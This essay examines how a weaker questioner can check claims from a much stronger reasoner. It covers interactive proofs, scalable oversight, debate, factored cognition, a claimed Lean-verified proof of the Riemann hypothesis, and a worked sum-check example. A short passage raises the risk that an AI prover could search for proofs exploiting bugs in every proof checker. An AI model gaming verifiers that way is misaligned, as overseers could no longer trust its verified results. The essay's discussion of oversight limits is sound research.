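# The limits of checking a much stronger reasoner by asking it questions

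## What it means to check an idea by asking questions

Checking an idea by asking questions means testing a claim by questioning whoever makes it, when the questioner could not have worked out the answer alone. Complexity theorists, the computer scientists who classify problems by how much time and memory they take to solve, have studied this since 1985 as interactive proofs. AI safety researchers took it up later in their work on scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

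Both fields involve a weaker *questioner*, who asks questions and then decides, and a stronger *answerer*, who replies and whom the questioner has no reason to trust. Complexity theorists call the questioner the verifier and the answerer the prover. In experiments where AI systems argue before a person, that person is the questioner and is called the judge.

For example, an answerer says that White can force a win from a chess position with most of the pieces still on the board. The questioner knows the rules but plays badly, and she may ask anything.

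The claim that White can force mate means that White has a move after which, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on until mate. Suppose Black has about 30 legal replies at each turn and gets 20 turns. White's plan needs only one move per position, but it has to meet every reply, so the full plan covers 30²⁰ lines of play, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, which is far too many for anyone to read. Playing the answerer and losing would not prove the claim either. In *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, a man makes a claim of this kind to a crowd, and a nerd objects that the man could beat them every day for a century and some line they had not yet tried might still defeat him.

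A crowd can test a man's claim to have a winning strategy in chess by asking him a short series of random questions, each following up on the last. The crowd will either expose him or become as confident as it likes that he has one. This follows from IP = PSPACE, a 1990 theorem in complexity theory whose proof uses polynomials.

### Four things a questioner might want

The crowd ends up convinced that White wins but still cannot play the winning moves. A questioner might want to *find* the answer by working out for herself that White wins. She might want only to be *convinced*, to have strong enough grounds to accept the claim. She might want to *understand* the claim well enough to say why White wins. If the claim is false, she might want to *locate the flaw*, which is the Black reply that makes White's plan fail.

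A reader can check every step of a proof without grasping the intuition behind it. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). In 1985, when he was starting graduate school, his advisor gave him a handwritten manuscript. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor then asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow writes, "I had nothing."

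Computer-checked proofs have made it common to have a proof that is verified but not understood. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, some came with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each inference. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had understood almost any of the proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a result that an AI model found and Lean has verified. It appeared online later that month with the label "Human understanding: some parts".

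Locating a flaw is yet another task. A liar in the fable gives himself away because his replies fail a test, but the crowd does not learn from this which Black move would beat him. A person can also locate a flaw without understanding much. *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the human judge has never seen. One AI system names Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 as the first mistake, another defends it, and they narrow their dispute to one inference simple enough for the judge to check, even if she does not know what the concepts in it mean.

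Most of the theorems concern conviction. They guarantee that the questioner reaches a correct verdict, but she learns nothing about the reasons for it.

### Completeness, soundness, queries and oracles

A questioning procedure must meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that the questioner accepts a true claim when the answerer defends it honestly. *Soundness* means that the questioner rejects a false claim with high probability, however cleverly the answerer defends it. A questioner could meet the first condition alone by accepting everything, or the second alone by rejecting everything. Soundness is more demanding because it must hold against every possible answerer, including one that knows the procedure in advance and has unlimited time to prepare. The questioner therefore doesn't need to understand the answerer's motives.

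Complexity theorists often require only that the questioner accept true claims at least two times in three and false ones at most one time in three. If she repeats the procedure 101 times with fresh random questions and takes the majority verdict, her chance of error drops below one in a thousand, assuming that errors in different runs are independent.

A *query* is one unit of checking, which may be one bit read, one step inspected or one human judgement used, depending on the theorem. The *query complexity* of a question is the smallest number of queries that always suffices to decide it. Imagine a million closed boxes and the claim that one of them holds a coin. A questioner working alone may have to open all million, but if an answerer points to the right box, she opens only one. If the answerer instead claims that every box is empty, pointing no longer helps. When a single box does hold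 a coin, opening a thousand boxes at random will reveal it only one time in a thousand, and to be certain she must open them all.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the number of queries because human time is scarce. Earlier theory mostly concerned which problems a procedure could settle at all.

An *oracle* is a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect. Each question counts as one step, however hard it would be to answer by other means. A chess endgame tablebase, which stores the correct result for positions with up to seven pieces, is close to an oracle. A player looks up a position and gets "win", "loss" or "draw" without an explanation.

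*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) both model human judgement as an oracle. In the later paper, the oracle is a function that takes a question, coded as a string of bits, and returns 0 or 1. The aim is to settle a wide range of problems while calling that function as rarely as possible. An oracle is a sensible way to model judgements whose rules nobody has managed to write down, such as whether an argument is fair, but it also means that no procedure can examine the reasons behind a judgement.

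### How hard the claim is

Theorists describe the power of a procedure by the class of problems it can settle. Four classes matter here, and each contains the one before. All four concern how the computing resources needed grow as a problem gets bigger, so "chess" here means chess on boards of any size.

**P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in moderate time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. One example is finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map.

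**NP** is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in moderate time. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But if someone supplies the list, a computer can immediately check all 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows of a comparably short proof for a "no" answer.

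Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open question when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. He believes they differ, as does Aaronson (2026), who puts the probability at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. The standard example is working out who wins a long board game, though Yuen's *A visit from Alice and Bob* notes that the number of rounds must have a moderate limit. The computer plays one sequence of moves to the end, records the result, then backs up a move and tries the next option, reusing the same memory. It stores little more than the current sequence, though it may run for longer than the age of the universe.

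**NEXP** is like NP except that the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. Suppose a short computer program defines a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries by computing whether any given two countries share a border, and the problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the map so that no neighbours match. A valid colouring would prove that they are, but it would have to list the colours of about 10³⁰ countries.

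### Whether checking is easier than finding

On the hopeful view, a weak party can supervise a strong one because checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike, in a workshop talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, says that "evaluation is easier than generation". He cites the general belief that NP is larger than P, along with everyday examples. Spectators can see who is winning a game they could never play professionally, and people can choose a smartphone they could not build. A programmer may miss a bug in a large body of code but readily confirm it once someone points to the line and supplies an input that triggers it. Leike grants some exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He maintains that the principle holds for academic research, including AI alignment research. *Why I'm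 optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay by Leike, lists the principle as one of five reasons for optimism.

The bug example shows less than it seems to, because confirming a reported bug only requires checking the place the answerer points to, while certifying that the code has no bugs requires ruling them out everywhere. Leike himself says that an assistant that finds some of the problems may not find all of them.

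His appeal to P and NP also needs care, and not only because the question is open. The standard NP problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all hold at once. Since 1999 many researchers had assumed that solving it takes time 2^(cn) for *n* variables and some constant *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this in October 2026, so the gap between finding a solution and checking one is smaller than those researchers had supposed. Nothing has changed in practice yet, because OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and that includes any input that fits in a computer. Theorems about how running time grows are therefore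 a poor guide to how much harder finding is than checking on a given task.

Skeptics argue that checking an idea can take as much knowledge as finding it, or more. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from NP can't show that checking is easier than finding in general. His counterexample is that writing a program that eventually halts is easy, but no general method exists for deciding whether someone else's program will halt.

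A questioner who receives a program she can't understand can send it back and ask for one she can check. This works when a checkable solution exists and the properties she can check are the ones she cares about, but often they aren't. A company that hires a contractor to write part of an app can run the result to see whether the buttons work. Checking for security holes takes someone who knows about security, and that person might have been able to write the code without the contractor. Wentworth thinks the problem is fundamental. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that most of the difference between his picture of AI and that of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, comes from Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify.

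The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Checking could be *easier* than finding even if finding took a thousand years and checking took ten. A supervisor needs checking to be *easy*, or at least feasible.

### The price of a judgement

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) considers an AI system that takes so many actions that people can't put enough work into each one to understand it, though they could understand any single action with enough work. He thinks this case is more central to oversight than the one people tend to picture, a contest with a system whose actions no human could ever understand. He developed many of the paper's ideas in conversation with Ryan Greenblatt and Ansh Radhakrishnan.

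If reviewers have 10,000 hours to judge a million actions, each action gets 36 seconds. A reviewer who can judge any single action correctly, but needs a day to do it, is of little use at that rate. A good method of questioning would let reviewers judge better in the same 36 seconds, or equally well in less time. Shlegeris adds that delay is also a problem, since an AI agent may have to wait for the verdict before it can go on. He also raises the possibility that larger models will learn more from each judgement, which would let developers use fewer judgements and make each one much more carefully.

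He accepts that some actions are so subtle that checking one would use up a project's entire budget, and for those it no longer matters whether checking is impossible or just too expensive. For the rest, it is useful to ask how reliable a verdict people can reach with a given amount of effort. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* takes a similar approach, modelling the probability that oversight succeeds as a function of the capabilities of the overseer and the system being overseen.

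Checking an idea by asking questions is limited in three ways. The first limit is the number of queries, since a sound procedure may still need more judgements than anyone can supply. The second is the form of the claim. An answerer can help a great deal with "there is a coin in one of these boxes" but hardly at all with "there is no coin". Likewise, a claim about chess rests on exact rules, which the questions in the fable use, while a claim that an essay is fair rests on people's judgements. The third is the questioner, who makes mistakes and may know too little to judge even a small step. The simplest oracle model leaves this limit out because it treats whatever the oracle returns as correct.

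## Whether every correct idea breaks into small checkable steps

In mathematics, any correct idea that has a proof can be broken into small checkable steps. A *formal proof* is a list of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. A person could in theory check the list by hand, but it has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely equal spheres can be packed, is about 500,000 lines long and took people about 20 work-years to write. AI has since taken over much of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

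### What a proof checker does

Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, treats a statement as a *type* and a proof as an object of that type. A type is a kind of object. The number 7, for example, has the type "whole number". A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a step applies this function to a proof of A, Lean only has to check that the input has the right type. A proof of a deep theorem consists of a huge number of such steps, and checking each one requires no insight.

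Nobody writes proofs out at this level. An author, human or AI, writes commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction on n", and a large body of software works out the full proof object. Even many mistakes in that software do no harm, because a small program called the *kernel* checks the result against the rules and accepts or rejects it. The author is the answerer, and the kernel is a questioner whose only question is whether each step follows by a rule.

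A person who relies on Lean still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. The axioms are the easiest to check, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Lean has three standard axioms, and if a dishonest author used a fourth that assumes the theorem, it would appear in the list.

Kernels do have bugs. In the summer of 2026 Ramana Kumar produced an invalid Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. (The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted the proof. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one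 expression, and a week-old version of nanoda inspected it but missed the error.

People run several checkers because they expect a bug in one to be absent from the others. This protects well against accidents, but less well against an answerer who chooses the proof and can search for one that exploits a bug in each checker. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, had never seen an AI agent try this without being told to, but he took the risk seriously enough to write a checker called con-leche. He wanted it to come with a proof that it would never accept a proof of a false statement (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

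The formal statement causes more trouble in practice. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) in response to OpenAI's October release of 722 papers. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the attached code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that it had passed the kernel could easily have believed that Lean had checked the whole result.

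### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some trivial cases, the function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this matters because it sets the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below a given point can differ from the predicted number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the zeta function.

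Alpöge worked with Claude for months to get the proof. By his own account, he had two ideas that combined well in a toy problem, and he steered the work towards a setting where the same combination might succeed. The template was an old argument by Stepanov for a version of the hypothesis that replaces whole numbers with polynomials. That argument uses something like differentiation, which whole numbers lack, so Claude proposed a substitute, a long chain of operations called theta lifts, with about √X links for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

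*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components. The outline is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in establishing an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes, which takes the chain of theta lifts and a good deal of other modern number theory. A zero to the right of the critical line would make those sums exceed the bound, so there are no zeros there. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line, which rules out zeros to the left as well.

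Alpöge published only Lean code, without a paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, roughly seven times the size of Mathlib, the library Lean's users have built together since 2017. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

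Checking it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through four questions that Buzzard had posed the week before:

- Is the formal statement the right one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all got the same raw proof out of it.
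- Does it prove that statement and not a lookalike? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did con-leche and several checkers by other people in other programming languages. They worked on an inert export, so no malicious code in the source files could interfere.

The Riemann hypothesis is a theorem. Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo on the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rest on, and he found no axioms beyond the standard three.

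Mathematicians still can't read the proof. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of the files contained comments and that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the whole. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them mature theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem never uses, but this removed at most 8%, and the result would not compile. A prose version would not have helped much. Alpöge first said that one came to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge then admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

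Within a week, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, rewritten in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000. The compact edition passed six kernels. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but Jay says an ordinary computer can compile the new one in an hour or two.

A reader who spent ten seconds on each line, sixteen hours a day, would finish the original in a little over eight years and the compact edition in two weeks. In both cases she would have checked less than she thought, because one line can stand for thousands of the kernel's steps and people miss errors even in proofs of ordinary length. She might also reach the last line with no idea why the theorem holds, as Fortnow did with his advisor's manuscript.

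### Objections to proofs that nobody has read

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued against machine verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it. They argue that nobody will do this with a verification too long and dull to read. Their objections concern specification, regress and utility.

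The complaint about specification is that a machine can only check a formal statement, and somebody still has to make sure that it matches what people meant. Buzzard's 38 cases show that this is a real problem. So does the finding by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). But the complaint does not apply to the Riemann proof. The statement is short, experts had agreed on it before anyone had a proof, and there is no written argument that the code could fail to match. The complaint is much more serious for claims like "this software is secure", where writing the statement correctly may be most of the work.

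A program that checks proofs must itself be checked, which raises the worry of a regress. The worry is justified, since the false Collatz proof passed two checkers. Con-leche's guarantee doesn't end the regress, because it assumes that set theory is sound and depends on a proof that a program had to check. But the doubt shrinks at each stage. To reject the Riemann proof on these grounds, one would have to believe that a single false proof exploits a different undiscovered bug in every checker, including checkers with proofs of their own correctness.

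That leaves utility, which is what most mathematicians are unhappy about. McBurnett records that Buzzard told a reporter "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a common feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and lose value as a proxy once machines can produce them without it. These points about understanding are right, but knowing that a theorem is true can be very useful even without knowing why. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could show that it never errs only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The test no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and people can run it without reading 17 million lines.

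In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that for something to count as a proof, mathematicians must also be able to understand it and pass it on. Part of their case is that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because in principle they can check it alone. Anyone with a decent computer can now do that for the Riemann hypothesis, though they will be relying on a machine and not on their own understanding of the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede's definition would change what we call Alpöge's code, but it would not give anyone a reason to doubt the theorem.

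Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, is closer to a questioner's position. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), written a week before the Riemann proof appeared, he says he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who sees deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean automates the skeptic's role, and a person who reads its certificate has not gone through the dialogue herself.

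I think Friedman is right about what she misses, but "authority" is a misleading word for it. An authority asks people to defer on matters they can't check, whereas anyone can rerun a kernel, and strangers with every incentive to find a mistake did so within a day. Mathematicians also relied on each other's word long before Lean. A commenter on Frank Calegari's blog points out that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but mathematicians accept it anyway. Calegari himself, writing as Persiflage (2026), says in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that a proof could once exist only together with its author's understanding, that the two are now separate, and that the work on RH can now begin.

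### Proofs too long for any lifetime

Sernau's rewrite used the same axioms as the original and was more than 200 times shorter, so the length of a first proof is a poor guide to the length of the shortest one. But in any fixed system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have no short proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that a stronger system can make some of those proofs much shorter, a result now called his speed-up theorem.

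A self-referring sentence shows how this happens. Take Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and let G be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of G with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If such a proof existed, G would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove it false by exhibiting the proof. Peano arithmetic would then prove both G and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and G is true.

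G still has a proof in Peano arithmetic, which consists of checking that each string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is not a proof of G. Each step is trivial, but the universe has too few atoms to write them all down. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a proof of G in the stronger system, and a person can read it in a minute.

Gödel's theorem is more general. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are theorems whose shortest proof has length n in the stronger system and length greater than f(n) in the weaker one. The logician Harvey Friedman found an example that doesn't refer to itself, a statement about finite trees. Its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has a length of at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below, but it has a short proof in a somewhat stronger system.

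A questioner who asks one question every ten seconds, sixteen hours a day for sixty years, asks about 126 million. If she insists on inspecting every step in the weaker system, she will never accept G, even though it is true and the answerer is honest, which is a failure of completeness. The answerer can get around this by offering a stronger axiom, but she can't decide whether to believe it by checking only the kinds of steps she already knows how to check, since Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The decision is easy in this example because hardly anyone doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a much stronger reasoner might offer an axiom that she has no way to assess.

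### Splitting up questions outside mathematics

Most ideas worth checking have no formal proof. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016) proposes a way to break them up anyway. A person receives a question and a short time to answer it, and may pass sub-questions to other people who work under the same rules. To judge whether a drug trial supports its conclusion, she might ask whether the researchers assigned patients at random, and whether enough patients dropped out to change the result. Whoever receives the question about dropouts could split it further. The hope, called *factored cognition*, is that a large enough tree of such people could settle questions that none of them could settle alone.

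The number of people needed grows quickly as the tree gets deeper. If everyone asks three sub-questions, a tree with five levels below the top needs 364 people. A tree with ten levels needs 88,573, and at fifteen minutes each, that adds up to about eleven years of full-time work for one person.

Ought, a research non-profit, tested the idea on people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Its researchers wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the bad arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed a great deal about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. The result is discouraging because film reviews are about as easy a subject as one could choose, but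 the experiment was small and early, and better instructions might have helped.

Ought later replaced the people with language models and got better results. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues (2023) split questions about scientific papers into smaller tasks and revised the splits they saw fail. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. The researchers could tell which splits needed work because they could read the papers and knew the right answers, but a questioner facing a much stronger answerer can't check the splits that way.

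John Wentworth argues in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022) that the scheme is an infinite bureaucracy and would work about as well as one. The parts of real problems interact, and finding a split that keeps the interactions under control may take most of the insight needed to solve the whole problem. For example, suppose one software module rejects any file name containing two dots in a row, which an intruder could use to reach private folders. A later module decodes special characters, and some harmless-looking names turn into two dots. A reviewer who sees only one of the modules will call it safe, because the security hole comes from the order in which they run.

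This objection is strongest when the people in the tree have to work out for themselves how to split the question. A questioner has an easier task, because the answerer can give her the split. He can show her this hole as easily as any other bug, by giving her a file name that gets through. But if he claims that the software has no holes, she has to make sure his list of sub-questions leaves nothing out, which requires thinking about the whole program at once.

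Some steps are also small only for an expert. "Is this a theta lift?" is a short question, but nobody can learn to answer it in fifteen minutes. The tree can split the definition into further definitions, but each person then handles symbols without understanding their purpose. Lean's kernel can work this way because its rules are exact, but people who judge whether a piece of evidence is convincing need to know what it is about.

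Mistakes also add up. If each of the 364 people is right 99% of the time and one mistake anywhere spoils the answer, the whole tree is right less than 3% of the time. Many real arguments can withstand some mistakes because their conclusions have several independent supports. In some false arguments, the flaw is spread over so many plausible steps that no party can feasibly find it.

### Whether people can understand anything

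The physicist David Deutsch is much more hopeful. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares human minds to general-purpose computers, which can all run the same programs and differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in the same sense, and that people can make up for slow thinking and poor memories with paper and machines. He considers the idea that some truths are forever beyond human understanding no better than belief in the supernatural.

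If he is right, no AI system can have an idea that people cannot grasp. The Riemann proof gives his view some support. Within days of its release, people and AI systems had greatly shortened it and mapped its argument. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it. Nobody there seems to have thought the proof was beyond human understanding.

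But Deutsch's claim is about what people can come to understand given enough time, and a supervisor has to decide within a limited time. Even if two computers differ only in speed, one may be a billion times faster than the other. An explanation that would take a questioner ten thousand years to absorb can't help her decide. A reviewer with 36 seconds for each action of an AI agent has the same problem on a smaller scale.

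Some truths also lack a useful explanation. In one chess ending with seven pieces, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force mate against the best defence. Computers established this by working backwards from every final position, and strong players can't explain the purpose of most of the moves. A defender of Deutsch can fairly reply that we understand why the win exists because we understand the program that found it, but this only gives us confidence in the method. A player who asks why the winning side's queen goes to one square rather than another often gets no reason except that the other moves take longer or give up the win.

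### Knowledge that is not held as an argument

In all these cases the answerer has an argument, even if it is far too long. But much of what people know doesn't take the form of an argument. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of recognizing a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how.

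Machine learning can produce this kind of knowledge too. Poplin and colleagues (2018), at Google, trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it identified which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that a person's sex could be identified from the retina, and the network's answers could not show them what to look for.

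The network's judgement breaks into small steps, each a multiplication or addition that anyone can check. But those steps prove only that the network gives a certain number for a certain photograph, not that the eye belongs to a woman. The link between the number and the person's sex lies in what the network learned from hundreds of thousands of earlier cases, and it doesn't appear in any step of the calculation.

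Asking the holder of an idea for reasons may make things worse. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when the researchers asked why. A questioner who checked their stated reasons step by step would have been examining something that played no part in the choice.

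Beth Barnes describes a more promising approach in *Imitative Generalization* (2021) that builds on a proposal by Christiano. Researchers would search for written notes that are plausible in themselves and that let a person label the known cases correctly, instead of asking a network to justify one judgement. The person could then read the notes for anything suspicious and use them to label new cases. For telling dog breeds apart, the notes might say that a husky looks like a wolf. The approach works to the extent that what the network has learned can be put into words. If that knowledge consists of a million faint regularities, the notes will be as hard to read as the network itself.

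A questioner can also ignore the answerer's reasons and test how often it is right. If it judges 300 fresh cases, chosen at random, and gets them all right, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below 1%. To run this test, she needs the correct answers for comparison. Those are easy to get if the question is a patient's sex. They are much harder to get when an AI system that has learned from a million company histories advises against a merger, because if the directors take the advice, nobody finds out how the merger would have gone.

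## Questioning one answerer about a formal claim

A questioner doesn't have time to check every step of a very long proof. If the claim is about a calculation with exact rules, she can question the answerer instead and skip nearly all the steps. This leaves a small chance that a lying answerer will convince her of a false claim, but she can make that chance as small as she likes.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this kind of conversation, the interactive proof, in 1985. That same year, László Babai introduced his own version, in which the questioner shows the answerer the result of every coin she tosses.

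### Why the questions have to be random

Suppose a man claims that two wines taste different, but the questioner can't tell them apart. She tosses a coin where he can't see it to decide which wine to pour, then gives him a glass and asks which it is. If he can taste the difference, he is right every time. If the wines taste the same, he can only guess, and his chance of naming 20 glasses in a row correctly is less than one in a million. She can therefore become convinced that the wines differ without tasting the difference herself.

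Complexity theorists use the same test on networks. The answerer claims that two networks differ in more than the labels on their points. The questioner secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks which network she started from. If the two networks differ only in their labels, the answerer can't tell from the shuffled copy which one she picked.

The wine test is worthless if the man knows the order of the glasses in advance, and interactive proofs in general also depend on questions the answerer can't predict. If the questioner tosses no coins, the answerer can predict every question and write out the whole conversation for her to check without him. That transcript is an ordinary written proof of the claim, so the problem belongs to NP. Checking a written proof at random, without any conversation, doesn't seem to add much either. Theorists widely believe that MA, the class of problems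 such checks can settle, equals NP. Interactive proofs get their power from making the answerer commit to each reply before he learns the next question.

### The sum-check protocol by hand

Many interactive proofs rely on the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised. It lets a questioner check a sum with a huge number of terms while working out only one value herself. An example with eight terms can be done on paper.

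Take the polynomial g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc. The answerer claims that the values of g add up to 12 over all eight ways of setting a, b and c to 0 or 1. This is true, since the values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100, and 114 counts as 13.

The questioner first asks him to replace a with X and add up g over the four settings of b and c. The honest reply is 8X³ + 2X + 1. It equals 1 at X = 0 and 11 at X = 1, and these add up to 12, the total he claimed. She then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 2. His reply equals 69 at X = 2, so he must now defend the claim that g adds up to 69 over b and c when a is 2. She does the same for b and c, with random choices 3 and 6. That leaves a claim about the single value g(2, 3, 6), which she works out herself.

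The table shows this conversation next to one with a liar who claims that the sum is 13.

| Step | Honest answerer | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | 12 | 13 |
| Reply with a left open | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Value at the challenge 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Reply with b left open | 34 + X | 34 + 3X |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 34 + 37 = 71 |
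| Value at the challenge 3 | 37 | 43 |
| Reply with c left open | 16 + 5X | 16 + 11X |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 16 + 27 = 43 |
| Value at the challenge 6 | 46 | 82 |
| Her own value for g(2, 3, 6) | 46: accept | 46: reject |

The liar can't send the honest first reply, because it adds up to 12. He sends a different polynomial, which passes her check but gives 71 at the challenge, where the true value is 69. Each round leaves him with a new false claim to defend, until he has to maintain that g(2, 3, 6) is 82.

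He escapes only if one of his false polynomials gives the true value at the number she picks, because from then on he can tell the truth. Two different polynomials with no power above X³ agree at three points at most. The questioner rejects any reply with a higher power than g allows, so at most 3 of the 101 possible challenges let him escape in the first round. The replies about b and c have no power above X, so at most one challenge lets him escape in each of those rounds. However clever he is, his total chance of escape is at most 3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 5/101, or about 5%.

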